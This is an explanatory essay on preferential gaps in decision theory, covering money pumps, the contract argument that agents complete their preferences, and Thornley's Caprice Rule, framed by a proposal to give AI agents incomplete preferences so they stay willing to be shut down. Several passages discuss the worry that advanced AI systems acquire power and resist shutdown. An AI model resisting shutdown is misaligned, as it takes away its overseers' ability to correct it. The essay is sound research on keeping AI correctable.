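# Preferential gaps: whether agents with incomplete preferences keep them or fill them in

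## What a preferential gap is, and what it would mean to fill one

A preferential gap is a lack of preference between two options that persists when one of them is made slightly better or worse. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how agents choose, where an agent can be a person, a firm or a computer program. Most of that theory assumes that agents' preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. Preferences with at least one gap are incomplete.

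John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility (the probability-weighted average of some numerical score) if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness is one of the four, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley stresses in the essay *There are no coherence theorems*, so an agent with even one gap falls outside the standard model. For decades this mattered mainly to economists and philosophers of value. It became a practical question in AI research when Thornley argued that designers should give artificial agents incomplete preferences to keep them willing to be shut down. He defended the idea in a comment on *Why not subagents*, an online essay which holds that agents tend to complete their preferences. If they do, a safeguard built on gaps might not last.

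### Telling a gap from indifference

The definitions start from one relation, liking one option at least as much as another. This is the usual starting point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006).

- An agent strictly prefers A to B when it likes A at least as much as B, but does not like B at least as much as A.
- It is indifferent when it likes each at least as much as the other.
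- It has a preferential gap when it likes neither at least as much as the other.

Indifference and a gap look the same in a single choice, since either way the agent prefers neither option. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, points out that we could relabel every case of indifference as a gap in an agent with complete preferences without changing how it behaves. The distinction matters in practice only if small changes to the options affect gaps and indifference differently.

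An experimenter can distinguish a preferential gap from indifference by offering the agent A or B. If the agent prefers neither, the experimenter improves A slightly to make A+ (a "sweetening") and offers A+ or B. Suppose A and B are pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills. Adding a bill to the first pot makes the agent prefer it, and removing one (a "souring", written A-) makes the agent prefer the second. The agent is indifferent between the original pots, since any improvement or worsening of either creates a preference.

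Choices between careers are different. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, compares a career in accounting with one in skydiving. Suppose someone prefers neither, and the accounting firm then adds a dollar to the yearly salary. She prefers the accounting job with the extra dollar to the original, but the dollar is unlikely to make her prefer accounting to skydiving.

If she were indifferent between accounting and skydiving, she would prefer the sweetened accounting job to skydiving, because she prefers it to the plain accounting job. She does not, so she is not indifferent. Since she has no strict preference between accounting and skydiving either, she has a gap. This argument assumes that if an agent is indifferent between two options, whatever it prefers to one it also prefers to the other. Anyone who rejects that principle can resist the conclusion.

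Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Ronald de Sousa gave a version in 1974, and in the mid-1980s Joseph Raz used insensitivity to small improvements as his "mark of incommensurability". Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection listed it last of seven arguments that philosophers had offered for the existence of incomparable options. These writers mostly ask whether one option is *better* than another, which is a question about value. Chang's answer is that options in hard cases stand in a fourth relation, "on a par", besides better, worse and equally good. Preference is an attitude of the agent, so an agent who thinks two careers are on a par may still have a preferential gap between them.

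By definition, a gap need only persist under *some* small change. A large enough raise will still persuade most would-be skydivers. Gustafsson also assumes symmetry, meaning that if a gap persists when one option is made slightly worse, it should also persist when the other is made slightly worse instead, since whatever makes the comparison perplexing affects both options.

### Could it be only ignorance?

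A sceptic can accept that people report such attitudes but deny that they have preferential gaps. On this view, the job-seeker has an exact ranking but doesn't know what it is. Nobody can predict precisely how happy two careers would make them, and the difference a dollar makes is smaller than the error in that prediction. The sceptic says that if she had perfect information, the dollar would settle her choice.

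Uncertainty about outcomes cannot by itself explain away a preferential gap. A textbook agent who is unsure how much she would enjoy skydiving averages over the possibilities to get a single number. The extra dollar raises the average for accounting, so if the two averages had been equal, she would prefer accounting with the extra dollar. A gap requires something more, such as an inability to settle on any one set of probabilities. *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* (Mandler, 2025) identifies that inability as a source of indecision in its own right, which accepts that the gap is real instead of explaining it away.

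Another version of the objection appeals to coarse perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and seems indifferent between them, yet clearly prefers the unsweetened cup to the sweetest. Perhaps the dollar, like the grain of sugar, is too small a difference to notice. But the job-seeker does notice it, since she prefers the job with the extra dollar to the same job without it. She just cannot see how the dollar bears on skydiving. Ignorance is a less plausible explanation when the choice is between familiar ice cream flavours. Someone who has eaten pistachio and mint for years may prefer neither, prefer mint with chocolate chips to plain mint, and still not prefer mint with chocolate chips to pistachio.

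In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang likewise rejects the idea that one of the three familiar relations holds in her hard cases and we merely don't know which. A subtler alternative is that "better career" is vague in the way that "bald" is. Some philosophers think vague words have sharp boundaries that no inquiry could locate, and on that theory a full ranking exists but we cannot discover it. Chang later agreed that the small-improvement argument does not rule out vagueness by itself and that a separate argument is needed.

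This leaves the dispute about value open, but it is a weaker objection to gaps in preference. A ranking that the agent can never consult does not guide its choices. And if preference means a pattern of choice, gaps can exist, because a programmer could write an agent that has them. Thornley's comment on *Why not subagents* describes the pattern, in which the agent reliably takes A+ over A but picks at random between A and B and between A+ and B.

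### Several utility functions, and the ways to complete them

The usual mathematical model of a gap replaces the agent's single utility function with a set of them. As Hill (2016) summarises it, this approach drops the completeness axiom and keeps the other standard axioms. The agent likes A at least as much as B only if every function in the set scores A at least as high as B. When some functions score A higher and others score B higher, the agent has a gap. According to Mandler, such conflict arises when people regard several utility functions as reasonable ways to decide.

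Some invented numbers show how this reproduces the career case. Suppose one function stresses security and scores accounting 10 and skydiving 4, while the other stresses adventure and scores them 3 and 9. Each additional $10,000 of salary adds one point to accounting on both functions. A $10,000 raise therefore brings accounting to 11 on the security function and 4 on the adventure function. Both scores are higher than before, so the agent prefers A+ to A, but skydiving still scores lower than A+ on security and higher on adventure. With a $60,000 raise, accounting ties with skydiving on adventure and scores higher on security, so the agent prefers accounting. With a $60,000 pay cut, the agent prefers skydiving. The gap remains for any salary change between these two, which is why, in Mandler's account, people with incomplete preferences give up a unit of one good only for a large amount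 of another.

*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) discusses two different situations that the same mathematics can describe. In one, an analyst has only a few statements from a person and asks which preferences hold in every model that fits them. The remaining gaps may then be in the analyst's knowledge, and more questions could close them. In the other, the gap is in the agent's way of judging. For example, the paper gives a rule under which one option counts as at least as good as another if it does at least as well on two of three criteria, unless it falls two or more points short on any criterion. Suppose one option scores (1, 1, 0) and another scores (0, 0, 2). The first does better on two criteria but falls two points short on the third, while the second does better on only one. Neither counts as at least as good as the other, even though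 the rule is fully specified.

A completion is a ranking without gaps that keeps every preference the agent already has. In the career case, the agent ranks A+ above A but doesn't rank B against either. Kaivanto (2016), in *Ensemble Prospectism*, calls this structure "mildly sweetened" and studies the whole set of its coherent completions, of which there are five if ties are allowed.

| Complete ranking | Offered A or B | Offered A+ or B |
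|---|---|---|
| B ≻ A+ ≻ A | takes B | takes B |
| B ∼ A+ ≻ A | takes B | takes either |
| A+ ≻ B ≻ A | takes B | takes A+ |
| A+ ≻ A ∼ B | takes either | takes A+ |
| A+ ≻ A ≻ B | takes A | takes A+ |

(Here ≻ means strict preference and ∼ means indifference.) No row leaves the agent free in both choices, because B would have to rank level with both A and A+, which is impossible when A+ is preferred to A. Every completion therefore adds at least one strict preference that the agent did not have. With *n* versions of A, there are 2*n* + 1 possible completions, because B can tie with any version or take any of the *n* + 1 positions above, below or between them. Three versions, for example, allow seven completions.

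The agent's present preferences don't single out one row. Whether anything else does depends on the kind of incompleteness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reflection or new information may reveal a single ranking that was there all along, or there may be several ways to resolve the gap, with the outcome undetermined. It may also be impossible to resolve, as when someone cannot say whether losing the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

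### Two sequences of offers

Arguments about whether gaps last rely heavily on two short sequences of trades. Both are money pumps, which are series of offers that can lead an agent, through choices its preferences allow, to a dominated result. A result is dominated if the agent likes it less than another it could have reached. In both pumps, the agent starts with A and knows from the outset what offers will come. Gustafsson insists on that knowledge because losing to someone who knows more than you isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality.

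In the **single-souring pump**, the agent may trade A for B and then B for A-. It has a gap between A and B and another between B and A-, so its preferences don't rule out either trade. But if it makes both, it ends up with A- when it could have kept A. The example goes back to Chang, who imagined swapping a hot cup of tea for coffee, and then the coffee for tea that was no longer so hot or fresh. She meant it as a challenge to philosophers who think that choices between incomparable options can be justified, because they must explain why making both swaps is irrational when each swap is rationally permissible.

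In the **single-sweetening pump**, the agent may trade A for B, and if it does, it may then trade B for A+. The risk is that the agent declines the first trade and keeps A, when making both trades would have got it A+. The version in *Why not subagents* uses pizza, with mushroom as A, anchovy as B and pepperoni as A+.

Both sequences involve a better and a worse version of one thing, and a rival that the agent does not rank against either version. The souring pump starts the agent with the better version, while the sweetening pump starts it with the worse. An agent that accepts every trade its preferences allow loses in the souring pump, and an agent that trades only for something it strictly prefers loses in the sweetening pump.

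Neither sequence forces the loss, because an agent with a gap can always choose the harmless branch without going against any preference. In the classic money pump, by contrast, the victim prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and strictly prefers each trade when making it. Even so, the two sequences have become the main examples used both to argue that agents gain by completing their preferences and to reply that they can avoid the loss while keeping their gaps.

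### What "filled in" can mean

Suppose an agent with the career gap goes through many such offers, and an observer reports that the gap has filled in. On the strongest reading, the agent's attitude has changed and it now *prefers* one option. If it now prefers skydiving to accounting, for example, taking the accounting job would go against what it wants.

The observer might instead mean that the agent now *chooses* one option reliably, which can happen with no change of attitude. An agent may settle all its unranked pairs by a fixed tie-breaking rule, such as taking whichever option is listed first, and it could drop the rule without acting against any preference. Some theorists would reject this distinction between reliable choice and preference. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference in terms of choice, and on that definition a reliable choice is a preference.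 Economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though philosophers still argue over what economists mean by the word. The distinction matters most when circumstances change, since a rule based on list order leads to a different choice when someone reorders the list.

Or the observer may mean only that the agent's past choices *fit* some complete ranking. This is a very weak claim, because any finite record of choices without cycles fits one. Suppose we draw an arrow from each option the agent took to each option it passed over. If the arrows never form a loop, at least one option has no arrow pointing at it. We can rank that option first, remove it and its arrows, and rank the remaining options the same way. The finished ranking agrees with every recorded choice, whatever the agent's actual preferences were.

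An agent's choices can fit a complete ranking even if it has not filled its gaps. Suppose an agent has a lasting gap, always chooses A+ over A, and tosses a fair coin once to choose between A and B and once to choose between A+ and B. Three of the four equally likely results fit a complete ranking. The exception is choosing A over B and B over A+, which forms a loop because the agent also chooses A+ over A. If the agent instead tosses coins over a hundred pairs that share no options, no loop can form, so its choices will fit a complete ranking whatever the results. But it still has its gaps, and may choose differently the next time it faces the same pair.

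Repeated offers are more informative. If an agent sometimes chooses A and sometimes B when offered both, does the same with A+ and B, but always chooses A+ over A, its choices match none of the five rankings in the table. Even then, as Cailloux and Destercke acknowledge, a defender of completeness can attribute the variation to random fluctuation around a complete ranking.

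## The case that agents gain by completing their preferences

An agent might also fill its gaps on purpose because it expects better results without them. The best-known argument for this comes from two AI alignment researchers, John Wentworth and David Lorell. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth had defended the opposite view, that an agent can keep its gaps indefinitely and lose nothing.

Wentworth's example was an agent that likes pepperoni or mushroom pizza more than plain cheese, and likes a pizza with both toppings best. It won't trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. He took this to be a real preference for keeping what it has, rather than a ranking that nobody has discovered yet. One way to build such an agent is as a committee of two, where one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and either can veto a change. Nobody can exploit this committee, because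 it never accepts a trade that leaves a member worse off.

Wentworth then showed that such a committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles, though an infinite list of options may need an infinite committee. Each member, or "subagent", has its own complete utility function. The mathematics is the same as for the set of utility functions in the career example, with the added rule that the agent keeps what it has when the functions disagree.

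Wentworth's main real-world example was financial markets. A market as a whole need not maximise a utility function, even if nobody can reliably extract money from it. The order of past trades affects which traders are now rich, so the market may hold different assets at the same prices. Traders don't spontaneously give their wealth to one another, so the market has no preference between one distribution of wealth and another. Wentworth still held this view in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), where he said that coherence theorems tacitly assume that an agent's preferences don't depend on the path it took. These theorems are supposed to show that any inexploitable agent maximises utility.

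Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, convinced Wentworth that he had overlooked contracts. The traders in Wentworth's model could swap goods but could not agree on future swaps. Soares argued that if they could, they would agree to terms that turned the market into a single utility maximiser. Neither man developed the idea for over a year. Then Thornley entered his shutdown proposal in a research contest, and Wentworth and Lorell wrote up Soares's argument in June 2023 as *Why not subagents*. They offered it as an informal sketch and hoped that someone else would make it rigorous.

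### The pizza contract

Two people, John and David, have to choose one pizza between them. *Why not subagents* gives them these utilities:

| | Sausage | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

John and David, as a pair, count as preferring one pizza to another only when both of them do. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the pair does too. Of the three pizzas, David likes anchovy best and John likes it least, so the pair has no preference between anchovy and either of the others.

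A few times in a row, someone offers to replace John and David's current pizza with a random one, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes trades from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes trades from anchovy to pepperoni. If they had allowed both trades, they could have moved from mushroom to pepperoni, which they both prefer.

So they sign a contract before the offers begin. John gives up his veto on trading mushroom for anchovy, and in return David gives up his on trading anchovy for pepperoni. The contract completes their shared preferences, so the pair now ranks sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

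A contract this simple may be a bad deal for one of them. If offers to replace anchovy with pepperoni are much more common than offers to replace mushroom with anchovy, David gives up a lot of anchovy and gets little back. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. When John and David sign, one lottery determines whether John loses his veto and another determines whether David loses his. They set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The only net effect is that they sometimes have pepperoni instead of mushroom.

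Suppose, for example, that the pair starts with mushroom or anchovy, each with probability 0.5, and receives at most one offer. If they have mushroom, the probability of an anchovy offer is 0.4. If they have anchovy, the probability of a pepperoni offer is 0.8.

| Agreement | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
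| Both give up their vetoes | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| John gives up his; David gives up his with probability 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

In the last row, the pair trades mushroom for anchovy with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and anchovy for pepperoni with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. The probability of anchovy therefore stays at 0.5, while 0.2 of probability moves from mushroom to pepperoni, and both people gain. In the middle row David gains nothing, and if a pepperoni offer were certain whenever the pair had anchovy, his figure would fall to 1.9 and he would be better off refusing the contract.

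David could give up his veto with any probability between 0.25 and 1, and both of them would be better off. David prefers the low end of that range and John the high end. But with 0.5, nobody needs to know the utilities, because the only change is that pepperoni replaces mushroom. That benefits any two people who both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, however strongly they feel about anchovy.

These gains are averages over the lottery's outcomes, and one of the two may regret the result. If the draw lets David keep his veto, the pair can still trade mushroom for anchovy but cannot go on to pepperoni. John's expected utility then falls to 1.3, below the 1.5 he had without a contract, so he would like his own veto back. The contract therefore works only if the parties can bind themselves. For a single agent with conflicting subagents, that means precommitting to certain trades or modifying its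 own preferences.

### From one contract to a general claim

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences "strongly incomplete" when the agent prefers one option to another but ranks neither against some third option. Here the pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom but ranks neither against anchovy. The gap between mushroom and anchovy survives a sweetening, because improving mushroom to pepperoni still leaves the pair with no preference between that option and anchovy.

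They claim that any agent that has strongly incomplete preferences and trades only for what it prefers can do better by completing those preferences at random. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A but does not rank B against either. It adopts a preference for B over A with probability *p*, and a preference for A+ over B with probability *q*. Raising *p* makes the agent end up with B more often, and raising *q* less often. The agent needs values of *p* and *q* that make it end up with B as often as before.

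We can find *p* and *q* by first setting both to 1 and checking how often B occurs. If B is now too frequent, we keep *q* at 1 and lower *p*. When *p* reaches 0, the agent only trades B away, so B is rarer than it was originally. Because the frequency changes continuously, some value of *p* between 0 and 1 restores the original frequency. If B is too rare when both are 1, we keep *p* at 1 and lower *q* instead. This happens in the pizza case, where anchovy falls to 0.3 when both people give up their vetoes and returns to 0.5 when *q* is 0.5.

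The other half of the argument deals with agents that are not strongly incomplete. For them, lack of preference is transitive. Suppose such an agent has no preference between X and Y, or between Y and Z. If it preferred X to Z, then Y would be unranked against two options that the agent does rank against each other, which would make the agent strongly incomplete. So it has no preference between X and Z. Its options therefore fall into groups, with no preferences inside a group and a preference between any two options from different groups. For any two groups, the agent prefers every option in one to every option in the other. If it preferred X to Y and Y to another member of X's group, it would have to prefer X to that member, which is impossible within a group. Numbering the groups from worst to best therefore gives the agent a utility function.

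Wentworth's 2019 pizza example is one of these harmless cases. Pepperoni and mushroom are the only unranked pair on that menu, so a utility function can give cheese 0, pepperoni and mushroom 1 each, and both toppings together 2. This function describes the agent's behaviour as long as a utility maximiser may keep what it has when two options tie. The gap becomes a problem only if we add an option such as pepperoni plus a dollar and the agent still won't trade mushroom for it.

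The proof shows that the agent is a "utility maximiser" only in the sense that it ranks a finite list of outcomes. Maximising *expected* utility also requires consistent choices between gambles, which need the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

From these two halves, Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable. As long as an agent has such a gap, some contract would improve its expected results by the standard of its original preferences, so it has an incentive to change. The incentive disappears only when no such gap is left, and a utility function then describes the agent. In the pizza example, one result of the lottery ranks pepperoni over anchovy over mushroom. The other puts both anchovy and pepperoni above mushroom but leaves them unranked against each other, and the pair can treat those two toppings as tied.

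The argument does not determine which completion an agent with many gaps will adopt. Wentworth and Lorell regard that as a bargaining problem among the subagents, and they expect a dominated result only if bargaining breaks down. They also admit that their model of trading is crude, since each offer replaces whatever pizza the pair has. If people offered specific swaps instead, John and David might want a mushroom pizza just because vegetarians would exchange it for sausage. They would then have to bargain over what each pizza is worth at a given moment, including what they might later trade it for. Mushroom would lose that extra value as time ran out, so they would need to commit to a policy that adapts rather than a fixed ranking.

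They conclude that designers who want to use gaps to keep AI systems willing to be shut down must find a way around the argument. They also challenge economists who say that no single utility function describes a real market. If those economists are right, contracts exist that would benefit all the traders, and a third party could arrange them and charge a share of the gains.

A commenter on *Why not subagents* questioned the economics behind this challenge. He and a colleague searched the literature and found no general proof that a market lacks a utility function. As far as he could tell, economists who deny that a market has a "representative agent" usually mean that the market doesn't behave like a typical individual in it. This weakens Wentworth's original case that markets have lasting gaps, though it does not show that their preferences are complete.

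### Vetoes as a Prisoner's Dilemma

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and his co-authors reached a similar conclusion in *Crystal Healing*. They had drafted the essay before Wentworth and Lorell published theirs, and released it three days later. They accept that an agent with gaps can avoid sure losses, but argue that it will often miss sure gains.

Their example is Atticus, an agent made of two subagents, one of which prefers A while the other prefers B. Suppose Atticus has B. Someone offers to trade him A plus a dollar for B, and then B plus another dollar for A. If Atticus accepts both offers, he ends up with B and two dollars. Both subagents prefer that to B alone, but the one that prefers B to A vetoes the first trade, so Atticus keeps B and gains no money.

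If the subagents know in advance that both offers will come, they only need to agree to accept both. In the harder version, Atticus gets only one offer. He is equally likely to start with A and be offered B plus a dollar, or to start with B and be offered A plus a dollar, and the subagents must decide whether to keep their vetoes before they learn which. If both keep their vetoes, he ends up with A or B with equal probability. If both give them up, the probabilities are the same, but he always gets an extra dollar.

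Each subagent still has a reason to keep its veto. Suppose each values its favourite option at 10, the other option at 0 and a dollar at 1. Each expects 5 if both keep their vetoes and 6 if both give them up. But if only one gives up its veto, Atticus always ends up with the other's favourite, so the subagent that kept its veto expects 10.5 and the other expects 0.5. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated.

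Gietelink Oldenziel and his co-authors therefore don't expect completion to happen automatically. They name four conditions that could make the subagents cooperate:

- they play the game repeatedly with no fixed end;
- they have a credible way to commit themselves;
- they are copies of each other;
- they can read each other's source code, so that each can cooperate on proof that the other will.

On this account, an agent with similar parts should complete its preferences more readily than one with dissimilar parts. The essay's title is a joke about the therapy-like process of getting the parts of a person to talk to and trust each other.

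They also describe a pressure against filling gaps, since every new preference might complete a cycle. An agent that prefers A+ to A, and then adopts preferences for A over B and B over A+, is exposed to the classic money pump. Checking for cycles is easy with three options but laborious with thousands, so an agent with limited computing power may be safer leaving some pairs unranked. They expect agents to weigh this risk against the gains they miss by leaving gaps, which could lead many agents to keep some.

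One reader questioned whether Atticus had to miss the gain. An agent can have gaps without containing subagents that veto trades. If it has no preference between B and A plus a dollar, it can still accept that trade and then the next one. The loss in the example comes from the veto, so Atticus has a reason to drop the veto but not necessarily a reason to fill the gap.

### Where the contract may fail

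Contracts that move an agent through a third option depend on trades that may be impossible. A commenter on *Why not subagents* imagined that John could be free, imprisoned or dead, and David alive or dead. Both would rather John were free than imprisoned, but neither would give his own life for the other's, so they share no preference between a future where only John lives and one where only David does. Suppose John is in prison and David is dead. A contract like the pizza one would take them first to John dead and David alive, and then to John free and David dead. Neither step is possible, because each would require bringing a dead man back to life.

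Another commenter replied that irreversibility matters here only because it gives certain trades a probability of zero. Wentworth and Lorell agree that zero-probability trades are an exception. The agent could still adopt a preference about a trade that will never come up, but it would gain nothing from it. Someone else suggested making the contract earlier, while the parties can still trade away "John dies tomorrow", but that helps only when they can foresee the choice.

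The commenter who raised the case thinks irreversible choices are common, and mentions how to live one's life and what kind of society to live in. Gaps also seem most plausible in choices between ways of life. Agents therefore have the least incentive to complete their preferences in some of the most convincing examples of gaps, and more incentive when the options are things people trade back and forth, such as financial assets.

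Even when every trade is possible, the parties may disagree about how likely each one is. Wentworth and Lorell concede that there may then be no probabilities that both would accept. Suppose, in the invented pizza example, that David thinks the chance of an anchovy offer is 0.1 and the chance of a pepperoni offer is 0.8, while John thinks the reverse. Each expects his own concession to come up far more often than the other's. David will sign only if his probability of giving up his veto is less than a quarter of John's, and John will sign only if David's is more than four times his own, so no contract of this form satisfies both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the disagreement might instead let the parties trade bets or insurance, but do not work out whether this would restore the argument.

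Subagents also lose something by negotiating a contract. In the invented example, John and David each gain 0.2, so if either loses more than that in negotiating, he is better off keeping the gap. One commenter added that subagents might dislike the process itself, for instance because they object to settling things by lottery.

Another cited a theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite about a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of a good. When it is uncertain whether a sale would benefit both, no voluntary bargaining procedure can guarantee, without an outside subsidy, that they trade whenever both would gain. Each has reason to misstate what the good is worth to them, so some worthwhile deals fail. David could likewise exaggerate his love of anchovy to get better terms.

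The theorem has limited force against the pizza contract, though, because it requires real doubt about whether a deal would benefit both sides. If John and David know how often each offer will come, they also know that the contract that keeps anchovy constant benefits them both, whatever their exact utilities. Either might hold out for a better share, but private valuations alone do not rule out an agreement. Agreement is harder when the parties also have private information about future offers, or when many subagents must settle many gaps at once.

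A reader of *Crystal Healing* doubted that agents always gain by completing their preferences. In the reader's example, John is going to have children, and chance will determine which ones. He has no preference now between the possible families, but once his children exist, he will refuse any reward for rewinding time and having different ones. Omega, a powerful being that philosophers use in thought experiments, tells John that his future self will turn down sure gains, and offers him a pill that will make him permanently indifferent between the families. If he takes it, he will later let his children be replaced for half a cent. The reader thought John should refuse the pill.

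A defender of completion could say that John has no gap here. Having one set of children is a different outcome from having them after erasing another set, and he already prefers the first. If the descriptions of outcomes include how they came about, the pill offers him no gain by his own standards. This reply defends the argument but narrows its scope. Wentworth's 2019 agent also kept whatever it had, and someone who sees an agent refuse to trade in either direction cannot tell from that alone whether it has a gap to fill or is attached to what it has.

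In his comment on *Why not subagents*, Thornley objects to the arithmetic. He imagines a designer setting the preferences of a myopic agent, which judges each offer without considering what will follow. The agent has a preferential gap between A and B and will face one of two money pumps, each with probability 0.5. The first works like the single-sweetening pump, so the agent does badly if it chooses A. The second swaps A and B, so B+ is available only after A and the agent does badly if it chooses B.

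If the agent chooses A with probability *p*, its probability of a dominated result is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 whatever *p* is, so the designer can't reduce the risk by committing the agent in advance to A, to B or to any mixture of the two. If the first pump has probability 0.6 and the second 0.4, always choosing B lowers the risk to 0.4, the lowest that any such commitment can achieve. Always choosing B also changes how often the agent ends up with versions of A and versions of B, so the new results are not simply better than the old ones.

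The calculation assumes that the agent cannot tell the two pumps apart when it makes its first choice. If it always started the first pump with A and the second with B, it could accept the first trade in both cases and avoid both losses. Wentworth replied that small examples like Thornley's implicitly assign most trades zero probability, and that an agent in a larger world, with many more opportunities to trade, would usually have something to gain by completing its preferences.

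Thornley also notes that commitments can help a myopic agent whose preferences are complete, for instance by making it accept a worse option that usually leads to a better one. To him, this suggests that the pizza argument is more about the value of commitment than about gaps. John and David lose out because they veto trades without looking ahead, and his main reply is that an agent with gaps can follow a different rule.

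## The case that agents can keep their gaps at no loss

John and David lose their pepperoni because of the veto, but a veto is only one way to choose with gaps. Thornley argues that with a better rule, an agent can keep every gap and still never end up with something it likes less than what it could have had. He first argued this in *There are no coherence theorems*, while criticising a standard argument in AI safety that advanced AI systems will avoid dominated strategies and so, by the coherence theorems, will maximise expected utility. That conclusion worries many people in the field, because they expect such systems to acquire power and resist being shut down.

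Thornley checked the theorems cited for the claim that only utility maximisers avoid dominated strategies, and found that none of them shows this. Several, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, connect a list of axioms to expected utility and aren't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it links undominated policies to maximising expected utility. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that they need to be complete.

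That leaves money pumps, which depend on assumptions about how the agent chooses and so are not theorems. The pump for completeness is especially important because, as Thornley notes, Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms all assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

### The Caprice Rule

Thornley began with the single-souring pump, in which the agent can trade A for B and then B for A-. He proposed a policy that relies on the agent's memory: "if I previously turned down some option X", then "I will not choose any option that I strictly disprefer to X". An agent that has traded A for B has turned down A, so it refuses A-. Refusing does not go against its preferences, because it does not prefer A- to B.

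Thornley also proves that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices and take them into account earlier (backward induction). Suppose the agent can either take X now or go on to a choice between Y and Z. It would take X if it preferred X to both Y and Z. If it goes on, the policy could make it act against its preferences only by forbidding the later option it prefers, say Y, and leaving it with Z. But the policy forbids Y only if the agent prefers X to Y. Since the agent also prefers Y to Z, it would then prefer X to Z by transitivity, and so would have taken X at the start.

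This policy does not help in the single-sweetening pump, where the agent keeps A and so misses A+. In reply to *Why not subagents*, Thornley therefore stated a broader rule, the Caprice Rule, for an agent with several utility functions. The first part is "Don't make a sequence of trades (with result X) if there's another available sequence" whose result scores at least as high as X on every utility function and higher on at least one. The second part is "Choose arbitrarily/stochastically among the sequences of trades that remain."

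In the career example, A is accounting and B is skydiving. A+ is accounting with $10,000 more in salary, which adds one point on each function, and A- is accounting with $10,000 less, which removes one point on each.

| Pump | Trades made | Result | Security | Adventure | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souring | none | A | 10 | 3 | yes |
| Souring | first only | B | 4 | 9 | yes |
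| Souring | both | A- | 9 | 2 | no, A scores higher on both |
| Sweetening | none | A | 10 | 3 | no, A+ scores higher on both |
| Sweetening | first only | B | 4 | 9 | yes |
| Sweetening | both | A+ | 11 | 4 | yes |

The agent may keep A in one pump but not in the other, because the rule compares each result with whatever else the agent could reach. It never has to rank accounting against skydiving. In a single choice between A and B, or between A+ and B, it can still pick either at random while always picking A+ over A, a pattern that no utility function fits.

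The Caprice Rule also removes the reason for John and David's contract, at least when they know what offers are coming. If they know they can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, the rule already stops them from staying with mushroom. Wentworth suspected that the rule does this by completing the agent's preferences lazily, one choice at a time.

### Agents that cannot foresee the offers

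An agent can follow the Caprice Rule in the sweetening pump only if it knows that A+ is available after B. Thornley argues that, whether or not the agent knows this, money pumps give it no reason to fill its gaps. An agent that foresees the offers can avoid the loss by following the rule. A myopic agent may keep A and miss A+, but it never learns that A+ was available, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Thornley doubts that the myopic agent's choice even counts as a dominated strategy, and compares it to not buying a lottery ticket that, unknown to you, would have won.

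Complete preferences would not necessarily protect the myopic agent from loss either, as Sami Petersen points out in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), a formal study of how agents with gaps can avoid losses. Suppose an agent is exactly indifferent between A and B, and believes that trading A for B leads only to B. It too may keep A and later regret it, because it doesn't know what else the trade could lead to.

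The dilemma is about what gives the agent itself a reason to change, but something outside the agent could also change it. One commenter pointed out that a myopic agent with cyclic preferences might pay to go round the cycle forever without minding, since every step satisfies a preference. We don't expect advanced agents to behave like that because the designer, evolution or training that produced them would have penalised the losses. The same pressure could fill gaps. Thornley accepts that training might make gaps hard to preserve, but he treats this as a separate problem from the coherence argument, in which the agent itself sees that it should change.

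He adds that a designer who wants to prevent losses would do better to give the agent foresight. In his example with two mirror-image pumps, the best commitment for a myopic agent still leaves a 0.4 chance of a dominated result. An agent that sees which pump it is in and follows the Caprice Rule reduces that chance to zero.

Wentworth replied that most agents look ahead but have only probabilities for what offers will come. When someone offers John and David anchovy for mushroom, they don't know whether they can later trade anchovy for pepperoni.

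Thornley answers by treating the uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose that trading A for B has a 0.5 chance of leading to an offer of A+, and that the agent would accept the offer with probability *p*. Trading then gives the agent a 0.5*p* chance of A+ and otherwise B. In the career example, with *p* = 1, the lottery averages 7.5 on security and 6.5 on adventure. A scores 10 and 3, so the agent has a gap between A and the lottery, and neither choice is dominated. Thornley says the same method works for any number of choices and chance events.

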